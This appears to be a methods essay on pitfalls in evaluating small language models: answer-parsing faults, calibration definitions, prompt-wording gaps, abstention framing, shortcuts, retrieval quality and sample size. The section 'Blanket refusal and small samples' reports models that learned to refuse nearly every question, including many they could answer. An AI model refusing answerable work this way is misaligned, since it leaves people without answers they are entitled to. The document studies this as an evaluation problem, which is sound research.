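Changing a prompt can affect a model's score without affecting its ability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026) examined this problem in open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its main analyses covered ten instruction-tuned models, five tests and five versions of each prompt, with 500 questions per combination.

One version asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the checking code looked for the answer at the start of the reply. It usually marked a reply that began with "The" or "Let" as wrong, even if the conclusion was correct. On a school science test, Qwen2.5-7B's score appeared to fall from 89.7% to 10.4%. When the researchers had the model add a single answer letter to the same written reasoning, its score returned to 89.6%. Across the five models checked, the faulty code removed 72% to 88% of the measured accuracy.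 In the crossed design, the same fault would make written steps appear to reduce accuracy sharply. To prevent this, the experiment should save every reply in full, require a marked final answer, and have a person score a sample by hand.

The measured calibration error also depended on how confidence was defined. Suppose a model gives the letter B a probability of 10%, the other answer letters 2% in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 88%. Its confidence in B is 10% by one common definition, but 83% (10/12) by another that counts only the answer letters. Switching definitions changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B's error fell from 0.891 to 0.066. Researchers should choose one definition before they see the results.

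Karmakar and Chatterjee measured robustness to wording as the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across four of the prompts. The correlation between model size and this gap ranged from −0.244 to 0.474 across tests and was never statistically significant. On SST-2, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, the gap was 8 points for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and 50 points for the larger Mistral-7B.

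These results don't show that size is irrelevant, because with only ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual significance test. Some of the gaps may also come from the checking code. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had a gap of 92 points on SST-2, so its worst accuracy was at most 8%, although guessing between two answers should give about 50%. It probably gave many replies that the code could not read. The crossed design therefore needs several wordings for each condition and a count of unreadable replies.

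The option to refuse needs similar checks, because offering the word "Unknown" can itself make a model refuse. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tests for this by moving the option to different positions and asking again without it.

The experiment should also word the penalty in more than one way. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a prompt that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Under both this rule and a 3-point penalty with no credit for refusing, answering gives a higher expected score than refusing only when confidence is above 75%. A model that follows the scoring rule should therefore refuse the same questions under both.

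A small penalty may not discourage guessing at all. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.5, 1 or 2, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 11%, 20% or 33%, respectively. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance, which is enough at the two smaller penalties. The study removes the right option, so every guess is wrong, but guessing can still be a reasonable strategy for a model that doesn't detect the removal.

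### Shortcuts, leaks and memorised answers

A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question without taking both hops. It might associate the title *Whispers* with Canada and guess Montreal without identifying the director. To check for this, researchers can replace the title with a general description, such as "a Canadian film from 1990", and drop the question if the model still names the right city.

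Supplied facts can also give away the answer, because the model can copy the only city in the prompt without connecting the film to the director. The facts should therefore cover several films and directors in random order. Another version can include a false birthplace for Jackson in the prompt, with an instruction to answer from the prompt alone. If the model still answers Montreal, it is relying on memory.

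Any added text might also change the result, whatever it contains. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by interrupting failed solutions and inserting relevant facts, facts from unrelated problems, or a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" Unrelated facts helped little, the remarks helped modestly, and relevant facts helped much more. Smaller models generally gained less from the relevant facts, so a small gain doesn't prove that a small model already knew them.

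The supplied passages also have to contain the needed facts. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B passages containing the answers to questions it had failed on its own, and the model got only 14.6% right. By contrast, *OKBench* (2025) reports that models with at least 3 or 4 billion parameters correctly answered 90% to 95% of multiple-choice questions about news articles when they had the article.

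Part of the difference comes from the answer format. Pandey required an exact match, and looser scoring raised the 14.6% to about 21%. The passages may matter more. They came from a random 2% of Wikipedia, yet 75.6% of the questions had a passage that contained the answer's words. A sample that small is unlikely to include the right article for so many questions, so many of the passages probably mention the answer without supporting it. A person should check that each set of facts is enough to answer its question.

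A model may not do its best even when it is given correct and complete facts. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on chemistry questions of one to four hops. Some models scored up to 25.6 percentage points higher when they searched for evidence step by step than when they received all the right passages at once. The crossed design should therefore also supply facts one hop at a time, although this does some of the planning for the model.

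Memorised test questions are easier to deal with. Researchers can draw new numbers for the sums and add a set of factual questions about invented people. If the model isn't given the facts about these people, it should score no better than chance, so any higher score suggests a shortcut. Questions about real facts are still needed because only they can test what the model learned in pretraining.

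### Blanket refusal and small samples

A model can refuse most of the questions it would get wrong by refusing nearly everything. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to abstain. With one search, it refused 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary version, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 points for each wrong answer, it learned to refuse every puzzle. To control for this, the experiment should report refusal rates separately for questions the model would get right and those it would get wrong. If a copy refuses 80% of both, it has not learned which questions to refuse.

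Checking for stable recall and shortcuts removes questions and can leave a very small sample. After the double check by Yu and colleagues, three of their models had only 17 to 25 two-fact questions left each. Pandey had just 11 questions that the smallest model could answer without a passage.

Suppose written steps correct 10 of 20 errors. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true correction rate is

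0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.5 ± 0.22

The true rate could plausibly range from 28% to 72%, so 20 cases are too few to tell whether steps correct a minority of these errors or most of them. With 200 corrections among 400 errors, the range narrows to 45–55%. If one question in 20 passes the checks and produces an error, the researchers need to start with 8,000 questions to get 400 errors.
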